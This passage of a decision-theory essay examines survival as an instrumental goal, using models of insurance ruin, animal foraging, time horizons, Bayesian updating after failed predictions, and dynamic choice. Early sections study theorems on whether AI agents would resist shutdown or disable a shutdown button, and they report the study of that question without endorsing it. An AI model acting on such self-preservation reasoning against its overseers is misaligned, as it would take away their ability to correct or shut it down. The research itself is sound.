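They also defined an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from that state on average across many reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, because it can only get the reward of that state. An agent that can settle in either of two states can choose the one with the higher reward, so its power is 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such random numbers.

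These results concern optimal agents, though Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. They hold for most reward functions, but not necessarily for a particular agent's. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that if we knew an agent received reward only in the shutdown state, that state would give it the most power. Because developers don't choose goals at random, the proportion of possible goals that favour survival isn't the probability that a real system will have such a goal.

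In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) objects that the earlier theorems assume too much about the agent's goals and environment. Tarsney's argument for survival is simpler. A dead agent can't affect anything, so the probabilities of outcomes are fixed. A living agent could usually produce the same probabilities by doing nothing, and it also has other options. These extra options can't lower the best expected utility available to it, and they raise it for some utility functions. So an agent that has a randomly chosen utility function and tosses a coin when indifferent is more than 50% likely to choose survival.

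If a living agent can shift the probabilities of outcomes in every direction from what they would be after its death, it will almost certainly choose to survive. It would even accept a small risk of an outcome it dislikes in order to survive.

Tarsney admits that this is somewhat idealised. The robot that has to let a door crush it is an exception, because it can't make delivery certain by standing still. Real choices also tend to open some possibilities and close others, and the argument gives no way to rank such options. Still, the argument captures what is right about the coffee example, that a living agent can usually do whatever a dead one can, and more.

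### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reaches a different result with a different kind of random agent. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assumes that we know nothing about her desires. He treats how much she wants each possible world as random and independent of how much she wants any other. The worlds are detailed enough to include what she chooses. Gallow proves that, for any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. If her only options are to live or to die, she is as likely to prefer dying as living.

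Gallow and Tarsney disagree here because they describe the outcomes differently. Tarsney assumes that a living agent can get the same outcome as a dead one by doing nothing. Gallow treats being dead and being alive but idle as different outcomes, and an agent may prefer either for its own sake. Gallow's approach is reasonable if we want to allow for every desire an agent might have. But to find out whether *other* goals give an agent reason to survive, we should leave out desires for life or death themselves, and then Tarsney's assumption is usually better.

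Gallow finds that Sia would tend to make choices that give her more choices later. Suppose she can take one prize today, which ends the game, or wait and choose from four others tomorrow. She takes today's prize only if she prefers it to all four, which has a probability of 1/5. When dying means losing many later choices, the same bias favours survival.

But more choices don't always mean a longer life. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she lives, she faces the same choice again. If the game has at most 100 rounds, she can take the safe option in any one of them or never take it, which makes 101 plans. Only one of these is to take the safe option in the first round, so if she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she will almost certainly pull the trigger at least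 once.

This example is artificial, since staying alive normally brings more choices. It also omits another bias that Gallow found, towards plans that leave less to chance, which counts against roulette. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow acknowledged that these biases can conflict and said he didn't know which would be stronger in a given case. He thought the way he had assigned probabilities to desires was his most questionable assumption. The same objection applies to Tarsney's random agents, because neither they nor Gallow's agents much resemble a system trained for a purpose.

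### Useful but not pursued

An agent may also decline to pursue something useful to it. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would probably help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026) similarly says in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He could use the money, but he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

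Thorstad applies this point to survival in a companion paper on AI systems that resist shutdown, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Survival may help an agent achieve one of its goals but hinder its goals taken together. Suppose the coffee robot also has the goal of obeying its owner, with a weight of 8, and the owner tells it to shut down and let the poor backup take over. By staying on, the robot gains 6 for the coffee but loses 8 for disobeying, so it should shut down.

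Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's thesis also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. In the coffee example, promoting a goal means making success more likely, but philosophers have proposed other accounts.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem in 2024 that doesn't depend on counting goals. Thorstad explains that it concerns an agent that can press its shutdown button, leave it alone, or make it less likely to be pressed. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will try to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If it prefers what it expects after shutdown, it will try to press the button itself. So the coffee robot would protect itself when its survival is worth 6 and press the button when its survival is worth −1.

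One of the conditions is that the agent doesn't intrinsically care whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural solutions drop this condition. He compares such agents to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when he asks. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running and still stop when asked.

Survival is therefore a very common derived goal, with exceptions that depend on the agent's other goals and on what would happen without the agent. Theorems can't establish how often actual AI systems resist shutdown, so researchers have to measure it by testing.

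### An insurance company that wants to last

In *Dynamic Decision Problems in an Insurance Company*, the economist Karl Borch (1968) showed how to derive utility from survival. The insurance company in his model starts with some capital, S, and makes a random profit or loss in each period. If its capital is below zero at the end of a period, it goes out of business. If its capital exceeds a limit, Z, it pays out the excess as a dividend.

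Borch wrote D for the expected number of periods before the company fails. In the simplest version, which the mathematician Bruno de Finetti had studied, the company gains 1 with probability p and otherwise loses 1. Its expected life (up to the limit on capital) is then:

D(S) = 1 + p × D(S + 1) + (1 − p) × D(S − 1)

The 1 counts the current period. The rest of the formula is the average time the company can expect to last after that period, given the capital it will then have.

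If the company wants only to last as long as possible, it should accept a contract when doing so raises its expected life. D therefore works as a utility function for money, even though the company wants money only to stay in business.

Borch worked out an example in which profits could take any size. With the limit on capital set at 4, the results were:

| Capital | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
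| Expected life in periods | 11.7 | 19.0 | 23.6 | 27.0 | 28.6 |

The first unit of capital adds 7.3 periods to a company's expected life, and the fourth adds only 1.6. A company that aims to survive as long as possible should therefore be cautious with money. With a capital of 2, for example, it should refuse to bet 1 on a fair coin, because the bet would reduce its expected life from 23.6 periods to (19.0 + 27.0) ÷ 2 = 23.0.

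The same company should accept the bet if it is about to end a period with a capital of −1. It will certainly fail without the bet, but accepting gives it an even chance of finishing on zero, which gives an average expected life of 5.85 periods. The company has the same goal in both cases, although an observer might think its attitude to risk had changed.

In *The Rescue of an Insurance Company After Ruin*, Borch later questioned the assumption that ruin is final, taking up a suggestion that an otherwise sound company may continue after it. A company that might be rescued has less to lose by failing, and so less reason to be cautious.

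These models don't show that companies value survival for its own sake. In an earlier paper by Borch, *A Utility Function Derived from a Survival Game*, the company's goal is to maximise the dividends it pays before it fails, with later dividends counting for less. It tries to survive only because it can't pay dividends after it fails.

### When gambling is the safest choice

The biologist David Stephens used similar reasoning in 1981 to model a small bird in winter. As *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) describes the model, the bird must store a minimum amount of energy by nightfall or it will die before morning. It can choose between two food sources with the same average yield, one more variable than the other.

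Suppose an animal needs 10 units of energy by dusk. It can have 8 units for certain, or an even chance of 0 or 16, which also averages 8. Its chances of surviving the night depend on what it has in reserve:

| Reserve | Takes the sure 8 | Takes the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ends with 8, certain to die | Ends with 0 or 16, 50% chance of survival |
| 3 | Ends with 11, certain to survive | Ends with 3 or 19, 50% chance of survival |
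| 10 | Ends with 18, certain to survive | Ends with 10 or 26, certain to survive |

With nothing in reserve, the animal should gamble. With 3 units it should take the sure food, and with 10 the choice doesn't matter. In general, the animal should choose the less variable food if its current reserve plus the expected gain is above the threshold, and the more variable food if the total is below it. *The two faces of risk* (Autzen, 2023) states this rule formally.

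In this model, food is valuable only for getting the animal past 10 units. With no reserve, the animal should choose a 10% chance of 16 units over a certain 8, even though the gamble yields only 1.6 units on average, because 8 units are not enough. With a reserve of 3, it should prefer a certain 8 to a 90% chance of 100, because the 8 units bring its total to 11.

Autzen points out that "risk" has two meanings here. The hungry animal seeks risk in the economist's sense, because it chooses the option with the greater spread of outcomes. But it avoids risk in the ordinary sense of danger, because that option makes it less likely to die.

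He also describes two models, published by John McNamara and colleagues in 1991, in which the best choice depends on whether the goal is survival or reproduction. In both models the animal feeds continuously and can starve, and its food options differ only in how variable they are. When food is plentiful enough for the animal to gain energy on average, an animal that only needs to avoid starving should always choose the less variable food. An animal that maximises its expected number of offspring should do the same while its reserves are low, but should choose the more variable food once they are high, because it has to store enough energy to reproduce before something else kills it.

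An animal that loses energy on average should always gamble on the more variable food source if it needs to reproduce. If it only needs to survive, it should gamble when its reserves are low and may do better to choose the steadier source when they are high. In principle, we could learn which goal an animal's behaviour serves by watching how it chooses food. But these models predict what natural selection favours, not what the animal wants, and experiments have given only mixed support to the rule about reserves.

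### Survival for how long

The winter bird has a clear deadline, but an agent that simply wants to survive doesn't. If its goal is to live for ever, it may have no way of choosing between a safe life and a dangerous one. With a constant 1% risk of death each year, the chance of surviving t years is 0.99ᵗ, which gets closer and closer to zero. With a 2% risk it is 0.98ᵗ, which does the same:

| Yearly risk of death | Survive 10 years | Survive 50 years | Live for ever | Expected lifespan |
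|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 0 | 100 years |
| 2% | 81.7% | 36.4% | 0 | 50 years |

The yearly risk of death has to keep falling for the chance of living forever to be above zero. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the chance would be about 98%. An agent that can't expect its risk to fall like this needs a time limit or another measure, such as expected lifespan.

The goal of survival doesn't specify a time period, and different periods can lead to different choices. Suppose a patient with a 2% yearly risk of death can have an operation that carries a 10% risk of killing her immediately but reduces her yearly risk to 1%. If she wants the best chance of being alive in five years, she should refuse, because the operation lowers it from 90.4% to 85.6%. If she wants the best chance of being alive in 50 years, she should accept, because the operation raises it from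 36.4% to 54.5%. The break-even point is a little over ten years.

The same thing happens to the animal with 3 units in reserve if we assume it burns 10 units every night. To survive one night, it should take the sure food, which gives it a 100% chance rather than 50%. But it would then start the next day with only 1 unit and have to gamble. If it gambles on the first day and wins, it starts the next day with 9 units and can play safe. Its chance of surviving both nights is 50% either way, so an animal with that goal would have no reason to prefer the sure food on the first day.

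Maximizing expected lifespan avoids having to choose a cut-off, but it can require accepting almost certain death. A gamble with a 99.9% chance of immediate death and a 0.1% chance of living for 60,000 years has an expected lifespan of 60 years, so an agent that cared only about this measure should choose it over exactly 50 more years. And if an agent had any chance of living for ever, however small, its expected lifespan would be infinite, so it would have no reason to prefer a 99% chance of living for ever to a 1% chance.

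Discounting solves both problems by giving later years less weight. In his numerical example, Borch multiplied the value of dividends by about 0.97 for each period of delay. If we treat years of life the same way, even an endless life is worth only 1 ÷ 0.03 = 33.3 discounted years. The certain 50 years are worth about 26 and the gamble at most 0.03. But a year of life a century from now would count for only about 5% as much as this year, and the idea of survival gives us no reason to use that rate rather than another.

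An agent that wants to survive in order to achieve another goal can usually get its time limit from that goal. A robot sent to fetch coffee, for example, needs to last until it delivers the coffee. An agent that wants survival for its own sake can also choose a time limit or a discount rate, but its goal is then more specific than "survival", and the agent needs a reason to count some years more than others.

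### Survival before everything else

If Paul Hughes allowed no exceptions when he put survival first in the 1998 debate, he was giving it lexical priority. An agent with this rule chooses the option that gives it the best chance of survival, and considers pleasure, friendship or anything else only to break an exact tie.

Suppose that going to a concert adds one chance in a billion to a woman's risk of dying, compared with staying at home. Lexical priority for survival forbids her to go, however much she would enjoy it. It would also forbid her to take the same risk to save a thousand strangers. She could go if the walk to the concert hall improved her health enough to make up for the danger, but her enjoyment still wouldn't be the reason. Since almost any two options differ slightly in danger, her other goals would hardly ever affect what she did.

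Giving survival lexical priority rules out any added risk of death for the sake of a concert, while giving it a very large but finite weight allows a small risk. If survival is worth 1,000,000 and the concert is worth 1, someone should go as long as the added risk of death is less than one in a million. Under standard expected utility theory, anyone who prefers living with the concert to living without it, and prefers both to dying, must prefer some gamble between the concert and death to staying safely at home.

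Ignoring any risk below, say, one in a million would not save the rule, because small risks add up. Someone who took a million separate risks of just under one in a million would have about a 63% chance of dying from one of them. She could limit her total lifetime risk instead, but then she would have to decide how large the limit should be and which pleasures were worth the risk, which would mean weighing survival against other things after all.

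Borch found the same difficulty in his insurance company. The majority shareholders might want it to last as long as possible, but then it should never pay a dividend, and he doubted that this was what they wanted. He compared four policies for a company with a capital of 4:

| Policy | Expected value of dividends | Expected life in periods |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 3, pay out 1 now | 6.21 | 18.3 |
| Keep 3.45, pay out 0.55 now | 6.23 | 22.7 |
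| Pay nothing until capital exceeds 4 | 6.19 | 28.6 |
| Pay nothing until capital exceeds 5 | 6.02 | 40.4 |

The policy of keeping 3.45 gives the highest dividends. But by giving up about 3% of the dividends' value, the shareholders could extend the company's expected life from 22.7 periods to 40.4. Borch thought some people might well choose this, and that a manager who cared about policyholders' security would try to balance the two aims. He didn't think actuaries or other experts could tell the manager how much weight to give each aim.

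## Recalculating priorities when a prediction fails

An agent bases its priorities on what it expects to happen. When a prediction fails, as when a robot finds its route closed or a patient who expected to die is still alive a year later, the agent has to decide which priorities to change and by how much.

The usual answer in decision theory is to update the probabilities, recalculate the expected utilities and leave the utility function alone. The agent updates by conditionalization, which means replacing the old probability of each hypothesis with its probability given what the agent has just learned. Bayes's rule gives the new figure for a hypothesis H:

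new probability of H = (old probability of H × probability of the observation if H is true) ÷ overall probability of the observation

The utility function stays the same because an observation is evidence about the world, not about what the agent values. Derived goals do change, since their value depends on the probabilities. The rule works only for an agent that already has values. *Evaluative Cognition* criticizes AI research on planning for generally assuming such an agent too, and for offering little explanation of where its values come from.

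### The screen and the thunder

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* describes an AI whose goal is a loud noise, to which it assigns a value of 100. It has a camera, a microphone and control of a computer screen. One night, after the programmers have gone home, it observes a thunderstorm. Flashes of light often come a few seconds before loud noises, and brighter flashes come before louder ones. The AI can't make lightning, but it can flash its screen.

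The AI is 80% confident that flashes of light cause the noise. If they do, a flash has a 95% chance of producing the noise. Otherwise, something else causes both the light and the noise (as lightning does), and flashing the screen will achieve nothing. Flashing carries a penalty of 1. If the AI does nothing, there is still a 1% chance of a real lightning bolt, which would bring a noise 95% of the time, so doing nothing has an expected value of 0.95.

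If flashes cause noise, then flashing the screen brings in 95, which is 94.05 more than doing nothing. If they don't, the AI can expect 0.95 from stray lightning either way. So if p is its confidence that flashes cause noise:

net value of flashing = 94.05 × p − 1

At 80% confidence this comes to 74.24, and the AI flashes the screen. The camera picks up the light, but no noise follows.

To see what the AI should now believe, imagine 100 cases like this one. The hypothesis is true in 80 of them, and a noise follows in 76 of those 80. It is false in the other 20, and no noise follows in any of them. The silence rules out the 76 noisy cases. That leaves 24, and the hypothesis is true in only 4 of them. Bayes's rule gives the same answer:

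0.8 × 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.24 = 16.7%

A second failure has the same kind of effect:

| | Confidence that flashes cause noise | Net value of flashing |
|---|---|---|
| Before trying | 80% | 74.24 |
| After one failure | 16.7% | 14.68 |
| After two failures | 0.99% | −0.07 |

The AI should therefore try once more after the first failure and give up after the second. Yudkowsky wanted to show that it doesn't need anything like pain or frustration to make it stop.

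The noise is worth 100 to the AI the whole time. If someone offers the AI a working loudspeaker for 50 after the second failure, it should accept, because it still wants a noise. An AI that had responded to failure by caring less about noise might refuse the offer.

Yudkowsky contrasts this AI with one whose values spread by association. After seeing lightning and thunder together, the second AI would become fond of flashes and keep flashing its screen even though no noise followed. It mistakenly transfers value from noise to flashes, and then to flashing its screen, even though the flashes that usually come before a noise don't come from the screen.

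### When many failures should change little

A failure counts heavily against the screen hypothesis because the hypothesis made success very likely. It would count less against a hypothesis that gave success a lower probability. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the screen hypothesis by 0.05, so they fall from 4:1 to 0.2:1 after one failure and to 0.01:1 after two.

Yudkowsky's example is curiosity. Suppose that programmers tell an AI that exploring for its own sake leads to a valuable discovery about once in a thousand tries, and that the AI is 98% confident that they are right. Each failure then multiplies the odds by only 0.999:

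| Failures in a row | Confidence that curiosity pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 416 | 97% |
| 947 | 95% |
| 1,694 | 90% |
| 6,086 | 10% |
| 8,483 | 1% |

Even if the programmers are right, there is a 66% chance that the first 416 tries will all fail, so the AI has learned very little from them. Yudkowsky says only that the payoff is very large. If a discovery adds 10,000 units of value and each try subtracts 1, the expected net value of a try is 8.8 at the start and doesn't fall to zero until the AI's confidence reaches 10%, after more than 6,000 failures. The AI's curiosity would be a derived goal throughout, though an observer might think the AI valued curiosity for its own sake.

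If the programmers were wrong, the same arithmetic would lead the AI to waste thousands of tries on a useless activity before it found out, so it matters where the 98% came from. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI starts out only 10% confident that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects the programmers to tell it so 90% of the time if that is true, and only once in 10,000 times if it is false. Its confidence rises to 99.9% if they tell it and falls to 4.8% if they say nothing. The rise depends mostly on how rarely the AI thinks the programmers would say this by mistake.

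Programmers therefore shouldn't exaggerate their certainty. Yudkowsky points out that if one in five of the statements they label 99% certain is false, the AI will learn to treat "99%" as 80%.

### The value of trying again

Yudkowsky also claimed that an agent should start a series of attempts if, and only if, the first attempt would be worth making on its own. He said he couldn't be bothered to prove this, and promised to name anyone who proved or disproved it.

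When an agent needs to succeed only once and every attempt uses the same resources, each failure lowers its confidence and makes the next attempt worth less. If the first attempt isn't worth the resources it uses, the later ones won't be either, and the agent gains nothing by reaching them. If the first attempt is worth the resources, the agent can make it and then stop.

But the claim is false if the agent can use a successful method again. Suppose an agent is 1% confident in a method that costs 1 per use, has a payoff of 100 and works 95% of the time if it works at all. In isolation, trying it is worth 0.01 × 95 − 1 = −0.05, so the agent shouldn't bother. Now suppose there are ten occasions on which it could use the method. The first try has a 0.95% chance of success, and a success would prove that the method works. Each of the nine remaining uses would then be worth 95 − 1 = 94. The first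 try is worth:

−0.05 + 0.0095 × 9 × 94 = 7.99

If the first try fails, the agent's confidence drops to about 0.05%. A second try would then be worth about −0.6, even counting what the agent might learn from it, so the agent should stop. A second try would be worthwhile only if the agent had at least 24 occasions at the start.

Ten possible uses lower the confidence the agent needs from about 1.05% to 0.11%, so the AI with the screen may be giving up too soon. If it would like a noise on ten more occasions, its third flash is worth nearly 8, compared with −0.07 in isolation.

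Learning something has this extra value only if it can affect a later choice. Someone who expects to die within a few months has fewer chances to use anything she discovers, so it may be sensible for her to stick to restaurants she already likes. If she turns out to have decades left, trying new ones is worth more, even if her enjoyment of food hasn't changed.

### Outliving a prognosis

An invented example shows how the rule works when the failed prediction is about survival. A patient's doctors think there is a 90% chance that she has the aggressive form of her disease, which kills 98% of patients within a year, and a 10% chance that she has the mild form, which kills 5% each year. Her chance of living another year is therefore 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 11.3%. She sets aside $10,000 of her $60,000 and spends the rest travelling with her sister.

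A year later she is alive. The probability that she has the mild form is now 0.095 ÷ 0.113 = 84%, and her chance of living for another year has risen to 80%. She couldn't have observed her own death, but that doesn't weaken the evidence. Her sister could have observed it, and the two of them should arrive at the same figures.

Suppose $10,000 spent on travel is worth 1 to her. If she is alive next year, the first $10,000 she has kept will be worth 20, because it will pay the rent, and each further $10,000 will be worth 2. If she dies before then, the money she has kept will be worth nothing to her.

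| | At diagnosis | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of living another year | 11.3% | 80% |
| $10,000 spent on travel now | 1 | 1 |
| First $10,000 kept | 2.3 | 16 |
| Each further $10,000 kept | 0.23 | 1.6 |

At diagnosis, she was right to keep $10,000 and spend the rest. Now she should save what she earns. She never stopped caring about the future; she had only thought it unlikely that she would be there. But she shouldn't plan exactly as a healthy person would, since there is still a 16% chance that she has the aggressive form.

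The $50,000 she spent is no reason to do anything. Having less money matters, but it would matter just as much if a thief had taken it. Suppose she has also paid a nonrefundable $5,000 deposit on a cruise and would have to pay another $3,000 to go. She should go if the cruise is worth more to her than anything else she could do with the $3,000, and she should make the same decision if the deposit had been $50. People often find it hard to ignore what they have already spent.

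New ways of protecting her own survival also become worthwhile. She now has a reason to take a pill to prevent a heart attack in ten years' time, which had little point at diagnosis. This is true whether survival is one of her ultimate goals or only a derived one, unless she wanted to live only for projects that she finished during the year. In that case, the good news gives her no reason to take the pill until she finds something new to live for.

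### Bad luck, wrong beliefs and bad decisions

If the patient's doctors are well calibrated, the things they call 89% likely happen 89% of the time, and about 11 in every 100 patients who get this forecast will outlive it. She is one of them, so her survival doesn't by itself mean that her doctors made a mistake, though she might feel that they did.

Her survival is still some evidence that the doctors are too gloomy. Suppose she had been 90% sure that they were well calibrated, and had thought that if they weren't, half of the patients given this prognosis survive. Once she survives the year, the probability that they are too gloomy rises from 10% to about 33%. That is a good reason to look up how their other patients did, which would be far stronger evidence than her own case.

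A bad result can come from a good decision. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, the economist Peter Hammond (2022) calls consequences predictably regrettable if they come from a mistake that should have been apparent beforehand. This excludes the unlucky results of a well-chosen gamble and results the agent couldn't have predicted because its model didn't include them, an omission that conditionalization can't fix.

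Hammond takes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to order it with a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems small. Then he realizes that he would certainly not pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. He has found a mistake without learning anything new about cars or radios.

By this standard, the patient decided well. Spending the whole $60,000 would have been a bad decision, because even at diagnosis the first $10,000 was worth 2.3 to her if she kept it and only 1 if she spent it. The decision would have been just as bad if she had died when predicted and never needed the money.

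Misreading the evidence is another mistake of this kind. Yudkowsky describes a cancer test that misses 2% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people, in a population where 1% have cancer. Of 10,000 people, 98 have cancer and test positive, while 990 test positive without having it. A positive result therefore means a 9% chance of cancer, though most people, including doctors, say 90%. If someone gave away her savings after a positive test because she thought death was nearly certain, she would have made a mistake, even if she turned out to have cancer.

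When a prediction fails, it is often unclear whether the agent was unlucky or held a wrong belief, but conditionalization can be used to calculate the probability of each. When the AI flashed its screen and heard nothing, there was a 16.7% chance that its hypothesis was true and it had been unlucky, and an 83.3% chance that the hypothesis was false. Flashing was a good decision in either case.

A prediction usually depends on several beliefs, so when it fails, the agent has to work out which of them is likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI also thinks there is a 1% chance that its microphone is broken. After the first silence, the probability that flashes don't cause noise rises from 20% to 81%, and the probability that the microphone is broken rises from 1% to 4%. The AI doubts the hypothesis more than the microphone because it was less sure of the hypothesis to begin with. It has no reason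 to suspect the screen, because the camera saw the flash. If the microphone picks up the next clap of thunder, the AI can stop suspecting the microphone too.

If the AI had become confident in its hypothesis because a more general theory predicted it, the failure also counts against that theory. Yudkowsky adds that a rival theory that predicted the silence gains support, and so may one invented afterwards, as long as the agent didn't use the result to come up with it. He thinks crediting theories invented afterwards is highly dangerous for human scientists, who are good at finding reasons for what they already know. A patient who outlives her prognosis runs the same risk if she credits her survival to what she happened to be eating.

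### Whether abandoned possibilities count

The patient ignored the money she had spent. Should she also ignore everything that might have happened but didn't?

Hammond has long defended forward-looking choice, which he calls consequentialism, in which an agent considers only what can still happen. According to an online summary that he has praised, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) assumes that an agent at a choice point should treat the rest of the decision as a new problem and choose as it would if it had started there. Hammond proved that an agent that does this in every finite decision problem, and whose choices don't jump when the odds change slightly, must maximise expected utility.

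It is easy to see why an agent that already maximises expected utility can ignore abandoned possibilities. Suppose it makes a plan before finding out whether an event E will happen:

value of plan = P(E) × value of what it does if E happens + P(not E) × value of what it does if E doesn't happen

Here P(E) is the probability of E. If E happens, nothing the agent does next can change the second part. So the best plan must already have included the best thing to do after E, and the agent will reach the same answer whether it follows the plan or recalculates. The patient could have written down at diagnosis what to do if she was still alive in a year. If she had calculated correctly, her instructions would match what she now wants to do.

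In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz writes that we might expect planning and acting to agree as long as the agent keeps the same basic desires and updates by conditionalization. The interesting cases are those where planning and acting disagree.

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, a puzzle posted on LessWrong, a being called Omega that reliably predicts people's choices tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega will give you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid $100 on tails. You learn all this only after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the $100. Paying now gets you nothing. But before the toss, someone disposed to pay can expect to gain 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while someone disposed to refuse can expect nothing.

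The argument for ignoring abandoned possibilities fails here because what you would do after tails affects what happens after heads, so the two parts of the sum are no longer separate. This doesn't settle whether you should pay. A forward-looking agent won't pay, and will do worse on average than one who would. Most choices aren't like this. For example, nobody cured the patient because of a prediction about what she would do with her savings.

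### Resolute choice

Agents also depart from their plans when their preferences change. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes Hammond's 1976 example of someone who is thinking of trying an addictive drug. She would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms her. Her second choice is never to take it, and the worst outcome is addiction. But once she has started, she will prefer to carry on.

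If she considers only what looks best at each moment, she will start taking the drug, intending to stop, and become an addict. If she predicts her later choice and plans around it, which economists call sophisticated choice, she will never start. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third approach, resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the plan that looks best at the beginning and carries it out even when she would rather do something else. A resolute agent takes the drug for a while and then stops.

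Resolute choice gets her the outcome she most wanted, if she can manage it. Suppose taking the drug and then stopping is worth 10 to her, never taking it is worth 5, and addiction is worth 0. She should start only if she is more than 50% sure that she will stop, and people about to try an addictive drug are probably not good judges of that. It is also unclear why she should stop when the time comes, since by then she prefers not to. If she cares about keeping her resolutions, she may prefer to stop overall. If she doesn't, McClennen is asking her to act on a preference she no longer has.

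Resolute choice would not require the patient to keep spending as though she were about to die. Lotito explains that an agent is inconsistent if it departs from its plan *without* new information, and the patient has important new information. Resoluteness is for people whose desires have changed or will change, but the patient's desires stayed the same when her expectations changed.

### Risks that are already over

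Some people have stable preferences that expected utility theory can't represent, and abandoned possibilities can make a difference for them. Lotito gives an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If you draw an orange ball, you get a fixed prize. If you draw a white one, you choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

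If the fixed prize is $1 million, many people plan to take the certain million, because they are sure to be rich whichever ball they draw. If the fixed prize is nothing, many plan to gamble, because they would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. But someone who has drawn a white ball faces the same choice in both versions, so a forward-looking agent must choose the same way in both.

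The economist Mark Machina disagreed. He thought that someone who has already borne a risk has "consumed" it, but that it is still relevant. Someone who planned to take the certain million can still consider the orange balls after drawing a white one, and so keep to the plan. Lotito treats this as essentially the same as resolute choice.

Critics replied that people with such preferences will change their plans halfway through and can lose money by their own choices. Machina answered that the critics assume these people are forward-looking in Hammond's sense, which is what such people reject. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) calls his answer "quite compelling". Hammond has since argued that only expected utility maximisers can always avoid predictably regrettable consequences. But the ranking he uses to decide which consequences are regrettable doesn't depend on what else might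 have happened, so Machina could make the same reply.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) asks whether an agent cares about risks for their own sake or only about the outcomes they might lead to. If it cares about the risks themselves, it isn't irrational just because it ends up with less money, since money wasn't all it wanted. This seems right, but it makes Machina's view much less attractive for someone who cares only about staying alive.

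Suppose two climbers have each decided to accept a lifetime risk of death from climbing of no more than 1%. One has already used up 0.9% on dangerous mountains, and the other has never climbed before. They are equally fit, and both are considering a climb with a 0.5% risk. If all they want is to survive, they have the same reason to go or stay at home, because surviving the earlier climbs hasn't made this one more dangerous. Yet if past risks count towards the limit, the experienced climber must refuse and the other may go.

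### The mother's coin

Machina's best-known example is about fairness. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again.

If the mother looks only at what can still happen, she seems to have no reason to refuse another toss. She has a treat, two children and a coin, just as she did before the last one. But the same reasoning would require another toss after every result, so nobody would ever get the treat. Most people think she should give it to Abigail because Benjamin has already had his chance.

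Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain why another toss would be wrong. If the mother tosses again only when Abigail wins, then Benjamin has a 1/2 chance of winning the first toss and a 1/4 chance of losing it and winning the second. His total chance is 3/4 and Abigail's is 1/4, which isn't fair. They also mention the simpler explanation that the treat belongs to Abigail once she has won it.

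Their own view is that a chance of getting something can be good for a person in itself, and that a 50% chance can be worth more than half of the thing. So the mother can prefer tossing the coin even though she doesn't mind who wins. They apply this to a harder case with three people, where someone can either give a whole good to the first person or toss a coin between the other two, whose winner gets slightly less. Tossing the coin spreads the chances more evenly, but once the coin has landed, the first person would get more from the good than the winner would.

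Bradley and Stefánsson think that the decision-maker should still give the good to the winner of the toss, because going back on the result would destroy the benefit of having given both people a fair chance. This is plausible for the winner. It is harder to see what the loser could still lose, except that he would never have had a real chance if nobody had meant to honour the toss.

Not everyone treats a past chance as the mother does. *When Fair Isn't Fair* reports an experiment on problems such as dividing raffle tickets between two equally deserving households. One household already holds ten red tickets, and most people give all ten blue ones to the other, so that each has an equal chance. If they then learn that the winning ticket is blue, most want to divide the blue tickets equally. This gives the first household a 75% chance overall, because it would also have won if the winning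 ticket had been red. The experimenters concluded that the most common attitude was a consistent preference for a simple rule of fairness. People may think they should equalize the remaining chances without considering past ones.

We can still describe the mother as forward-looking if we include the history in the outcome. "Abigail gets the treat after winning a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother ignored the toss". *Consequentialism in dynamic games* takes a similar approach to people who care about what someone else would have done in a situation that never arose. Hammond's theory also allows this, because a consequence can include anything that ought to affect a decision, including regret or sunk costs.

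But this could excuse almost anything. The patient could say that "staying at home after paying a $5,000 deposit" is a worse outcome than "staying at home", and go on a cruise she won't enjoy. One check is to ask whether she would have said she wanted this before she knew the outcome. The mother wanted to be fair before she tossed the coin, and would have said so. The patient probably never wanted to avoid losing deposits for its own sake. If she did, it was already one of her ultimate goals, and she should give it the same weight now as she did when she paid.

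## When the agent's model or its ultimate goals must change

The patient who outlived her prognosis had given that outcome a probability of 11.3%, so she could apply Bayes's rule when she was still alive a year later. An agent can't do that if it gave the outcome a probability of zero or never considered it.

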